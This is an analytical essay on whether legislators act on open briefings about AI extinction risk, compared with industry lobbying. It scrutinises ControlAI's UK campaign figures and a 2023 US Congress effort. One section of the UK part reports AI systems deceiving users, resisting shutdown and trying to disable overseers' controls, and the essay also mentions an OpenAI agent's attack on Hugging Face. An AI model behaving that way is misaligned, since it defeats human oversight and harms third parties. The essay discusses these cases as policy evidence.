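# How policymakers respond to open warnings about AI risk, compared with industry lobbying

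## What counts as an open briefing, as lobbying and as a response

Since 2023 a handful of advocacy groups have told legislators in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and a few other countries that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. They ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, and some now ask for a ban. Over the same years frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them), have lobbied the same governments with far more money and staff. Do lawmakers act when someone tells them plainly about an extreme risk from AI, and how does their response compare with what developers obtain by lobbying?

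The evidence is hard to interpret without clear definitions. "Acting" on a warning can mean adding a name to a public statement or rewriting a statute. The advocates who give briefings also lobby, in the legal sense. Most figures on briefings come from the organisations that gave them, which have an interest in good results.

### The warning

Advocates tell policymakers that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most fields. They say that engineers train such systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure a trained system will do what its makers intend. They warn that a system more capable than people could escape human control if it pursued other goals, and that humanity might not survive.

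Advocates seldom rest their warnings on their own authority, because they can cite a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement does not specify how extinction would happen or what governments should do. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), gives a narrower aim, which was to open up discussion because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

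The executives who signed the warning also run companies that lobby on AI law, so the developers are on both sides of the comparison. Their signatures have also raised doubts about motive. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and some British parliamentarians have since raised the same suspicion with Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In García Martínez (2025), *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she answers that scientists without a product to sell have given the same warning, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to forfeit millions in equity to do so. These points address motive but don't show whether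 the warning is true.

### Who hears it

A legislator without a government post (a backbencher) can speak, question ministers, propose amendments and bills, and vote, but rarely gets anything passed alone. A staffer, who works for a legislator or a committee, has no vote but often takes the meeting and writes the advice. Committee chairs have more staff and much control over what their committee takes up, so they can advance or stall a bill comparatively easily. Ministers run departments and, in Britain, decide what the government puts before Parliament; their American counterparts serve in the president's administration, not in Congress. Officials draft the rules and enforce them.

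Few of these people have time for AI. García Martínez found that British MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. She judged that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot. She met only those who agreed to see her, so the rest may well know less. Several MPs and staffers told her that technology firms often lobby them on AI's benefits.

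### Saying it openly, or leading with something milder

An open briefing is a meeting in which an advocate states the risk as they see it, including extinction, and says what they want done. ControlAI has built its strategy on such meetings. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to write policies aimed at superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and convince them to take a position. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* adds that a campaign must be open about both its strategy and its beliefs.

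In Britain a briefing takes about 45 minutes, and usually two advisers attend. They show the list of 2023 signatories, explain how developers train AI and why control might fail, and ask the parliamentarian to support a campaign statement in public. lgonza and a co-author (2026) give the statement's full text. They declare a conflict of interest because both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. The statement first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction to be treated as a priority. It then distinguishes specialised AI, which it says benefits growth and public services, from superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

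A signatory affirms that experts have given the warning, makes a security claim about superintelligence, and asks for regulation. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) treats this as acknowledging the concern about extinction. That seems fair, but signatories do not say they believe extinction will happen, and the statement does not mention a ban. The wording was still stronger than insiders advised. According to García Martínez, the MPs and staffers who saw the draft predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians have since signed.

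Groups that take the inside approach lead with modest, familiar or near-term concerns to keep their access and credibility. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, describes how around ten civil society organisations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, but the final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The drafters hoped it would lead to further discussions, and worried that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA wavered for two weeks and pressed the group to name the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

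The essay favours openness but concedes a good deal to the drafters. It accepts that groups that look like campaigners can lose their place in technical and diplomatic meetings, and that a useful measure can sometimes pass without anyone accepting the catastrophic-risk argument for it. The counter-argument is that nobody can defend such a measure when it becomes inconvenient, because nobody remembers why it was there.

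*The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, by the originator of ControlAI's plan, argues that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or extinction risk. It says policy organisations behave as if lawmakers had heard and needed persuading, and so worry about respectability and the Overton window, the range of ideas a politician can entertain without embarrassment. ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* offers some support. It reports over 300 meetings, in most of which the lawmaker had never had the risk explained before. The AI policy writer Dean Ball, whose view the CeSIA essay reports, disagrees about international policy circles. He thinks people there know the idea of human-level AI and dismiss it, partly because they see it as an American project. Speaking plainly carries little risk if policymakers are unaware of the danger, but if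 they already dislike the idea, a blunt first meeting may mean they refuse a second.

### Lobbying, and three accounts of how it works

Lobbying is paid, organised effort to influence public decisions through meetings, drafting, information or allied groups. This definition applies whatever the cause, and so does the one in US federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone whom a client pays, who makes more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three months. Conversations with congressional staffers count as well as those with senators, and so do the research and planning for them. An organisation with lobbyists on its own staff must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A salaried advocate who spends most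 weeks briefing congressional offices about extinction therefore meets the definition of a lobbyist, just as someone doing the same work for Meta would, but an unpaid volunteer does not.

Political scientists explain lobbying as exchange, persuasion or subsidy, and a small group without money has different prospects under each account. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) reviews the older accounts and proposes the subsidy account.

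The exchange account of lobbying holds that a group gives a legislator support, usually campaign money, in return for a favour, usually a vote. No court will enforce such a bargain, so either side can take the benefit and break its promise. The evidence that money buys votes is mixed, and the implied prices look absurdly low. One analysis that Hall and Deardorff cite implies that farm groups swung votes on the 1985 farm bill with an extra $180. Exchange also does not explain why congressional offices regularly listen to, and sometimes seek out, American think tanks and public interest groups that have no campaign funds or mass membership to offer. These findings predate super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on US elections, so exchange may explain more today than it did in 2006.

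On the persuasion account, the lobbyist knows something the legislator does not about voters' opinions or a policy's effects, and shares whatever helps the cause. The legislator knows this and discounts the information. Lobbyists should then concentrate on undecided legislators, and a group with little money can do well if it is credible and offers new information, which is roughly how ControlAI describes its own work. A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, in which ControlAI set out its plan for funders, objected in terms of "mistake vs conflict theory", the question of whether bad policy comes from errors that information can correct or from conflicting interests. Hall and Deardorff raise a more empirical problem, which is that lobbyists in the studies they survey spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them.

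Hall and Deardorff build the subsidy account on that habit. In their model, a legislator divides a limited stock of effort (their own time, staff time and expertise) between progress on one issue, A, and progress on everything else. A budget line marks the combinations the legislator can achieve, and the legislator's preferences determine which one they choose. Exchange and persuasion act on those preferences, while a subsidy moves the line and leaves them unchanged. If a lobbyist supplies material for a speech the legislator had already decided to give, the line shifts outward in parallel, and the legislator can spend much of the saved time on other issues. More often, they think, the help resembles a matching grant, in which the lobbyist will work up an amendment if the office assigns someone to it. The line then rotates because effort on A now produces more progress, and the legislator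 shifts effort towards A, sometimes leaving less for other issues.

Hall and Deardorff's model predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, prefer allies with procedural power such as committee chairs, leave opponents alone and seldom approach the uncommitted. Persuasion and exchange become important only when a legislator's view is weak, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. On this account, groups without money gain access easily because they can provide the research and drafting that an overstretched office lacks. Letters from their supporters can also make an ally work harder, quieten an opponent and perhaps sway a member in the middle. Hall and Deardorff do not conclude that such groups offset the influence of business, because analysis and labour cost money and those who can pay for more of them provide more help.

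Open briefings fit the subsidy model awkwardly at first because, under that model, lobbyists should avoid cold approaches to people who have never considered the subject. They fit better once a member agrees and wants something to do. For instance, lgonza reports that the MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment with ControlAI's input and that a cross-party group tabled it in March 2026. This affects how to interpret a conversion rate, the share of briefed lawmakers who then take the public stance the advocate requested. The rate measures changed minds if briefings persuade. If briefings mainly find people who would have agreed anyway and give them a text to support, it measures how many such people accept meetings. A count of signatures cannot rule out this selection effect.

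### What the public record holds

Disclosure rules determine how much of this an outsider can check. In the United States, a registered lobbyist files a quarterly report for each client. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, lists the main contents: the client, the individual lobbyists, codes for broad issue areas, the houses of Congress and federal agencies the lobbyists contacted, and the income or spending. A half-yearly report covers political contributions. A reader can learn that a company paid a given sum to lobby the Senate, but not which senator or staffer it spoke to, or what it argued.

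The audit found documents supporting the sums in an estimated 94 per cent of quarterly reports. It also estimated that 22 per cent may have failed to disclose lobbyists' earlier government posts properly. The law does not require GAO to look for people who never registered or to check whether the filings cover all lobbying, so high compliance among those who file is only limited evidence that lobbying is fully disclosed.

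Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings and keeps a register of consultant lobbyists, the firms that lobby for hire. Using these records, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings for the industry side between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one for ControlAI. The records leave out MPs' own meetings, special advisers' meetings, informal contacts and the work of companies' in-house teams. No official list therefore shows briefings of backbenchers by either ControlAI or AI developers.

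Organisations that lobby in Brussels declare their interests and yearly lobbying costs in the EU Transparency Register, and the European Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with them, so campaigners can count the meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of business lobbying, counted 97 senior Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry, a figure that *The current bottleneck is political will* repeats. The costs are the organisations' own estimates, and the meeting records list the subject but not what anyone asked for.

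### A scale of responses

Records of contact don't show how lawmakers respond. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time, so she looks at what they do afterwards. The scale below ranks these actions by how close they come to binding anyone.

| Step | Who can take it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a meeting | Any policymaker | Usually nothing, except for ministers and senior EU officials |
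| Voices concern privately | Any policymaker | Only the advocate's account |
| Signs a statement | Mostly legislators | The name and the text |
| Asks a question | Legislators, in the chamber, in committee or by letter | The official record, or a published letter |
| Tables an amendment | Legislators, ministers included | The proposed wording |
| Introduces a bill | Legislators, ministers included | The wording and the sponsors |
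| Votes | Legislators | The names, where the chamber records them |
| Government adopts the measure | Ministers, or the US president and agencies | The policy, order or government bill |
| Measure becomes law | The legislature, with formal assent | The statute |

Two American cases from autumn 2026 show how it applies. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that grew out of an OpenAI test. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Hawley's letter counts as a question, but Sanders's plan does not count as a bill until he introduces one. Neither case shows that a briefing worked, since Hawley was responding to an actual incident.

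A legislator's question can matter in itself. Hall and Miler, who extend the subsidy account to legislators' oversight of government agencies, point out that because such interventions take effort, an agency has reason to think that ignoring them may bring a damaging investigation. Signatures show different levels of commitment. lgonza rates signing an early day motion, a House of Commons motion that is seldom debated, as a low commitment and publicly backing specific legislation as a high one. lgonza also rates signing ControlAI's statement as high, but a middle rating seems fairer because the statement names no bill.

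A signature and a changed clause measure different things. A signature shows the position a legislator is willing to take publicly, and a campaign can report a running total, but it obliges nobody to do anything. A changed clause alters what a company must do, and it may need the agreement of only one committee chair or official, in a meeting that appears on no list. Deleting a phrase can leave a legal duty with no effect before any legislator has taken a public position. The scale also doesn't measure prevention. Hall and Deardorff count delaying an unwelcome policy as progress for a legislator who opposes it, and for a developer that wants no new rules, the best result is that no bill is introduced, which the scale would not register at all.

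## Open briefings in the UK Parliament

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began asking British legislators for meetings in the autumn of 2024. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, wants other campaigners to copy the method, so her two reports describe it in detail. For the same reason, she probably says more about the meetings that went well than about those that didn't.

### Getting a meeting

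García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. That was slow and reached few people, so she began cold-emailing members who had never shown an interest. More of them accepted than she had expected, partly, she thinks, because few have staff who can research the subject for them. When members didn't reply, she kept emailing, reasoning that an overloaded member answers whatever is at the top of the inbox in a free moment. Nobody took offence, and some thanked her for persisting. She tries to end each meeting by asking which colleague might be interested, and asks for an introduction if that colleague is hard to reach.

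García Martínez reads up on members beforehand, including their speeches in Hansard, the official record of debates. She has also learned not to hurry. In Portcullis House, where MPs have offices, an MP offered to fetch coffee at the start of a short meeting that was already running late. She declined, but her colleague accepted, and the MP spent five minutes in the queue. The colleague argued afterwards that visitors who rush to their talking points look as if they want to sell something and leave.

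### Inside the briefing

The advisers begin with the experts' 2023 statement on extinction, because an adviser who opened with "AI poses an extinction risk" would be asked how, and would have to prove it as a stranger with no scientific standing. García Martínez hands over the list of signatories, explains who the leading scientists are, and points out the company heads. Some members remark on a name they know, such as Bill Gates, and some are visibly uncomfortable that the people building the technology signed the warning. She tells them she felt the same and asked herself what was behind the concern, which leads into the technical part of the briefing.

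She summarises the technical part by saying that AI is "grown, not built", a phrase from *The Compendium*, a 2024 text by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and others. Because developers train an AI system on data, inspecting its neural network reveals little about how it works. She quotes a podcast remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that researchers perhaps understand 3 per cent of it. Amodei was guessing offhand, but he has no obvious reason to understate what his field knows. In her experience, parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when a system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. Some also assume that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. She explains that it need only work out that the strategy its developers intended serves its own goals poorly.

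The advisers then need to show that such behaviour happens. García Martínez uses *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming* (2024), in which Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, gave models a goal and found that some tried to disable their overseers' controls. She often brings *The Times*'s article about the paper, because newspaper coverage is a sign to politicians that voters may care. She also quotes Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who told the 2025 Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". To show public concern, she cites a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned, in which 79 per cent supported a British AI regulator and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. The poll is useful evidence of support for regulation, but these two questions do not show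 how many people fear extinction.

The case for regulation rests on a comparison with other industries. An engineer must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, a drug company must complete trials before it sells a medicine, and a regulator must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. In García Martínez's formal version of the argument, AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, those sectors must meet strict safety standards, and so AI should too. An opponent has to argue either that the existing standards are excessive or that AI is different. The second reply seems more promising, because engineers agree on how to test a bridge but there is no agreed test for whether a superintelligent system would stay under control. A developer could say this makes the comparison useless, while ControlAI can answer that a product nobody knows how to test should not be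 sold.

The advisers avoid terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) and "frontier systems", and leave out most of the detail. A member who signs will have to explain the decision to constituents and colleagues, so García Martínez judges an argument partly by whether the listener could repeat it. She keeps about 80 per cent of the pitch the same and experiments with the rest.

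The advisers end the meeting by asking the parliamentarian to support the campaign statement. At first they left practical steps until late in the conversation, and one parliamentarian interrupted to object, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now mentions these steps earlier. Signing takes almost no effort. On its *Campaign Statement* web page, ControlAI invites MPs and peers to send "a quick email", after which their names and photographs appear as supporters. Signing puts members' reputations at risk, because it publicly links their names to a warning of human extinction.

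### Objections

García Martínez encountered suspicion that company heads exaggerate the danger for gain, but she also often met people who had tried a chatbot and were unimpressed. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". García Martínez calls this view relatively common and admits that examples of alarming AI behaviour only partly overcome it. She jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch. Events have since given advocates stronger material than laboratory tests, and one of the campaign's leading supporters now cites an OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

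Another parliamentarian argued that if a system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it, because "that is what boards are for!" García Martínez treats such remarks as signs of a hidden assumption and brings it out with a question, in this case whether boards always prevent harm. Most people concede that they don't, but a case for regulation also requires some reason to think a state regulator would do better.

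Defeatists point out that governments haven't managed to remove videos of suicide from the internet, and ask how anyone could control something as powerful as advanced AI. García Martínez replies that this is why governments must act now, since nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. That is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't fully answer the doubt about whether the state can enforce rules on technology companies at all. A stronger answer seems to be that preventing a few companies from training very large systems may well be easier than policing millions of uploads.

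### Whom the advisers met

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held more than 150 meetings, 140 of them first briefings. She spoke to parliamentarians in 126 of those briefings and only to staffers in the other 14. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent. If those percentages apply to all 140 briefings, about 59 were with MPs or their staff, so she reached roughly one in eleven MPs' offices.

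Her estimate of how few parliamentarians knew much about AI dates from the first 70 briefings. Their staff knew slightly more. Both groups welcomed the chance to ask what they called "silly questions", and several who were used to lobbying by technology firms told her it was refreshing to hear about the risks. They may have said this out of politeness, but legislators with few staff hear mostly from people who ask for meetings, and until recently few people asked to discuss the risk of extinction from AI.

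García Martínez had expected Labour and Conservative meetings to feel different, but they mostly didn't. Seniority mattered more than party, and so did a member's background: a degree in computer science, past work on a related law or on problems such as climate change that require countries to coordinate, or a child working in technology. The supporters named on ControlAI's website include the Conservative Sir John Whittingdale, Labour's Anneliese Dodds and Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake. However, she gives no rates of acceptance or signing for each party, so her observation covers only the tone of meetings with people who had agreed to attend, not whether one party's members ignored her emails more often.

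The statement's wording may also help keep the issue nonpartisan. It calls for the government to keep its promise, which a Labour MP can support out of loyalty to the party's own commitment and a Conservative as a criticism of delay.

### From one in three to about one in two

By mid-May 2025, one in three lawmakers who had met García Martínez had signed. A year later the rate had risen to about 48.5 per cent according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, or "~1 in 2" according to a summary of results by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (Andrea, 2026).

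The 48.5 per cent figure excludes members who supported the campaign before they met ControlAI, and members who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the briefing began. These exclusions make the figure more credible, because counting these supporters would raise the rate and credit the briefings with people they had not persuaded.

The exclusions also mean that the rate doesn't account for all the signatures. lgonza counts 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, and says they came from more than 160 meetings. At a rate of 48.5 per cent, 160 first briefings of people who had not yet signed would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must then have come in some other way, and more than that if some of the meetings were follow-ups. lgonza attributes only five to ten to emails from constituents. The rest presumably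 signed after hearing from colleagues or reading ControlAI's messages.

The rise in the signing rate from one third to nearly half also needs explaining. ControlAI reports briefing over 150 British parliamentarians. If one in three of the first 70 signed, they supplied about 23 signatures. A rate of 48.5 per cent across 150 gives about 73, so the later 80 would have supplied about 50, a rate above 60 per cent. Perhaps the advisers improved, or later members felt safer signing a list that already had respectable names on it. But supporters had also begun introducing their colleagues, and people tend to introduce those they expect to agree. Some members briefed in early 2025 may also have signed later, which would raise the overall rate even if the later briefings were no more successful. It isn't possible to separate these explanations using the published figures.

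### Why half of those met is not half of Parliament

A conversion rate covers only the people who accepted a meeting, so it can mislead. Suppose an advocate emails all 1,000 members of a hypothetical legislature to offer a briefing. Of the 200 members who are already uneasy about AI, 40 per cent accept. Of the other 800, 10 per cent accept, so the advocate meets 80 people from each group. Afterwards, 80 per cent of the uneasy members sign (64 people), as do 15 per cent of the others (12 people). With 76 signatures from 160 meetings, the advocate can truthfully report a conversion rate of 47.5 per cent.

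If the same advocate had briefed all 1,000 members and been just as persuasive, the uneasy group would have supplied 160 signatures and the others 120, a rate of 28 per cent. The reported figure is much higher because uneasy members make up a fifth of the legislature but account for half of the meetings.

The conversion rate can also include signatures that the meetings did not cause. If half of the 64 uneasy signatories would have signed after reading the statement in an email, only 44 of the 160 people signed because of the meetings, but the rate would still be 47.5 per cent. To measure the effect of a briefing, ControlAI would have to choose at random which members to invite and compare how many in each group later signed.

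In the real campaign, the signatories' share of all seats is a useful lower figure, because ControlAI approached far more people than it met. Andrea says the British work began with "cold outreach to all lawmakers". lgonza puts the signatories at 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians without giving the total number of seats used, and the figure looks too high. The Commons has 650 seats, the Scottish Parliament 129 and the Northern Ireland Assembly 90, and the Welsh Senedd had 60 until the election of May 2026. The Lords has no fixed size, but 750 to 850 members is a reasonable range for recent years. The total is therefore between 1,679 and 1,779 legislators, and the 125 signatories make up 7.0 to 7.4 per cent of them. A share of 8.9 per cent would require a total of about 1,400, which is close to the size of the Commons and the Lords alone. Perhaps the calculation included the devolved signatories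 but not the devolved seats.

The 93 Westminster signatories are almost equally split between the Commons and the Lords, according to lgonza, so about 46 or 47 are MPs. That is 7 per cent of the Commons, and the peers make up roughly 6 per cent of the Lords. The 32 signatories from the devolved legislatures held over 11 per cent of the 279 seats there. They can speak and lobby colleagues, but only the 93 could vote on binding regulation at Westminster. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after lgonza's count, so some of the 32 may no longer be legislators.

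### Did support spread faster and faster?

ControlAI expected progress to be slow until enough members knew about the issue to tell one another, and García Martínez reports that this is what happened. The first signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters took a greater risk and the advisers were still working out how to explain the problem. Between about 10 supporters and 40 or 50, the total grew steadily with the number of briefings. After that, each new name took less effort, as supporters introduced colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange and more constituents wrote to their MPs. By early 2026, she writes, the message was "spreading faster and faster", members ControlAI had never contacted were joining in, and some were raising superintelligence in parliamentary debates.

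The published totals allow a rough check of García Martínez's account of a change of pace. One in three of 70 lawmakers is about 23 supporters in mid-May 2025, some five or six months after systematic briefings began, or around four a month. The total passed 100 in early December, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, which cited an investigation by *The Guardian*. That is about 11 a month, which supports his account. But going from 100 to 125 took another five months, at about five a month. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, put the total at more than 125 at the end of July, and ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still said "over 125" in August.

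Signatures came fastest in the second half of 2025 and then slowed. "Over 125" could mean as many as 145, and the campaign may also have given the list less priority by then. ControlAI had announced that it would spend 2026 turning support into policy, and in September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back Alex Sobel's bill for a ban on superintelligence, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Signatures can also slow because the people easiest to persuade have already signed. Whatever the cause, a projection from 2025's growth would have overestimated support in the following spring and summer.

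Outside events also drew attention to AI. García Martínez says that AI tools had begun producing sexualised fake images on a large scale, which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate, and that people could see the speed of AI development in daily life. By the end of 2026, events were probably drawing more attention to AI than any campaign could. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that on 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue's prominence had grown since he took office in July. That growth came after nearly all the recorded signatures, so it can't explain them, but it will make it hard to credit briefings for any later rise in support.

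lgonza admits that some members might have reached similar views without ControlAI, then argues that it was clearly the major contributor, because parliamentarians had acknowledged extinction risk so openly only in the UK. This is suggestive, but Britain differed from other countries in more than ControlAI's presence. It had hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its government had set up an institute to study AI risks. The campaign very likely caused members to sign its own statement, since they could not have signed without it. How many of them it made more worried about AI is much less certain.

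### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months is impressive. The figures below are lgonza's, except for some yearly rates, which are the totals divided by the time taken.

| Campaign | What it asked for | Support | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signing a statement that calls for regulation | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 |
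| Zero Hour | Backing the Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | about 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge | Backing a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 87 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joining a caucus with broad principles | over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signing open letters against net zero policies | about 50 MPs | about 3 years | 17 |
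| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signing an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | about 2 months | about 6,900 |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | A pledge by voters | 223,737 voters | about 12 months | no legislators |
| Results UK | Joining all-party parliamentary groups | over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 |
| Friends of the Earth, The Big Ask | Signing an early day motion | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |

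lgonza concludes that only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask matched ControlAI's speed, and that both had far more resources and started with advantages ControlAI lacked, such as founders with political connections or famous early supporters. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch. The Big Ask began with the singer Thom Yorke and had some 200,000 people writing to MPs.

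However, ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, while the People's Pledge counted only MPs. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or around 35 a year, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs over five and a half years, also around 35 a year, so ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than the campaign lgonza considers its closest equivalent. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez began asking for support in September, and counting from then reduces ControlAI's overall rate from 94 a year to about 75.

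Other choices make the older campaigns look slower than they were. An average over 15 or 40 years includes long periods in which a group mainly kept the members it had, so comparing the first 16 months of each campaign would be fairer. The Big Ask was almost certainly faster than the table shows. An early day motion lapses at the end of a parliamentary session, so if all 412 MPs signed the same one, they did so in much less than three and a half years. The claim that briefings produce more supporters per staff member is also doubtful in the comparison with Zero Hour. ControlAI's three parliamentary advisers recruited about 31 supporters each per year, while Zero Hour's one or two such staff, by lgonza's estimate, recruited between 22 and 45 each.

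The requests also differ, and lgonza's ratings of them are uneven. The Big Ask's request gets "Moderate-High" although it was only for an early day motion. ControlAI's gets "High", the same as Zero Hour's request that MPs back a specific bill. The novelty of the subject does count in ControlAI's favour. lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI's campaign, whereas climate campaigners could start from a problem that most MPs already accepted.

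lgonza selected the eight campaigns by hand, for variety, and describes them as well known and relatively successful. Choosing successful campaigns sets a demanding standard, which is to the comparison's credit. But another writer could choose a different eight, and two of these did not recruit parliamentarians at all. The list of starting advantages is also generous to ControlAI. lgonza counts public opinion as an advantage for the People's Pledge because a YouGov poll found 61 per cent in favour of a referendum. ControlAI's own YouGov poll found more support than that for regulating AI, yet lgonza records no favourable public sentiment for ControlAI. Nor does the list include the experts' statement, which the advisers rely on to open their meetings, or the government's existing promise to legislate.

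lgonza and the co-author, who made these choices, belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They took their data on the campaign from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff, and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They also publish their figures, so others can redo the calculations. ControlAI seems to have recruited quickly for a small team with an unfamiliar cause, at a speed other campaigns have matched. The larger difference, which lgonza acknowledges, is that the Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act 2008 and the People's Pledge contributed to the EU referendum, while ControlAI has yet to change a law.

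### In parliamentarians' own words

Some supporters have explained their views in public, and lgonza credits the briefings with 20 public statements on extinction risk from superintelligence. Even if each statement came from a different person, most of the 125 signatories have apparently done no more than sign.

Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, gave Ahmed her reasons in July 2026. She cited Britain's dependence on American and Chinese AI models and called for investment to keep "even a tiny stake" in the technology. She also warned of what she called a far more existential risk, and complained that news of the attack on Hugging Face had been hard to find. She would count it as success if Britain invested seriously in its own AI and formally recognised superintelligence as a security threat. A developer's lobbyist could agree with the first of these goals.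 The statement praises specialised AI before warning about superintelligence, so members can easily sign it with both goals in mind, and it is hard to tell from a signature which concern a member would put first if the two conflicted.

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, comes closer to ControlAI's view. In an endorsement on its website, he describes the possible consequences of superintelligent AI as "catastrophic—even existential" and argues that control must come first. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, an article by Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, supports a cause that ControlAI shares. It goes well beyond the statement, calling on Britain to lead an international pause. The article follows much the same order as a briefing, presenting warnings from Amodei, the head of MI5 and the government's AI Security Institute before Hunt's own argument. Hunt names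 ControlAI among the organisations that demanded a prohibition, but he doesn't attribute his opinion to a meeting with it.

Neither do Berger and Browne in these accounts. All three defend the position publicly and in their own words, which suggests that they hold it sincerely. The published list of supporters also includes Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, who must already have known the subject. Testimony from members who heard the same briefing and chose not to sign would be at least as informative, but García Martínez's reports record their views only as anonymous objections.

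## Open briefings in the US Congress and the Canadian Parliament

Advocates were briefing congressional offices on extinction risk more than a year before ControlAI sent its first emails to British parliamentarians. Akash Wasil, then working on AI policy at the Center for AI Safety, had 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June 2023. He described them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, under the name Orpheus.

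### Fifty to seventy meetings in 2023

Wasil had little political experience, and most of the people in AI governance he asked for advice had never spoken to a congressional staffer. One prominent figure told him not to try. He sent a short mass email to staffers who covered technology, mentioning his employer and a response he was writing to a federal consultation on AI accountability. So many replied that he doubts he could have got as many meetings on any other subject. He mostly met legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director, and he got only two introductions to members of Congress.

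He had expected staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but they thanked him for answering basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones. Some asked more about extinction, some about deepfakes, and others about how Congress could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked whether he had brought a draft bill. He hadn't, and he thinks offices would have taken him more seriously if he had.

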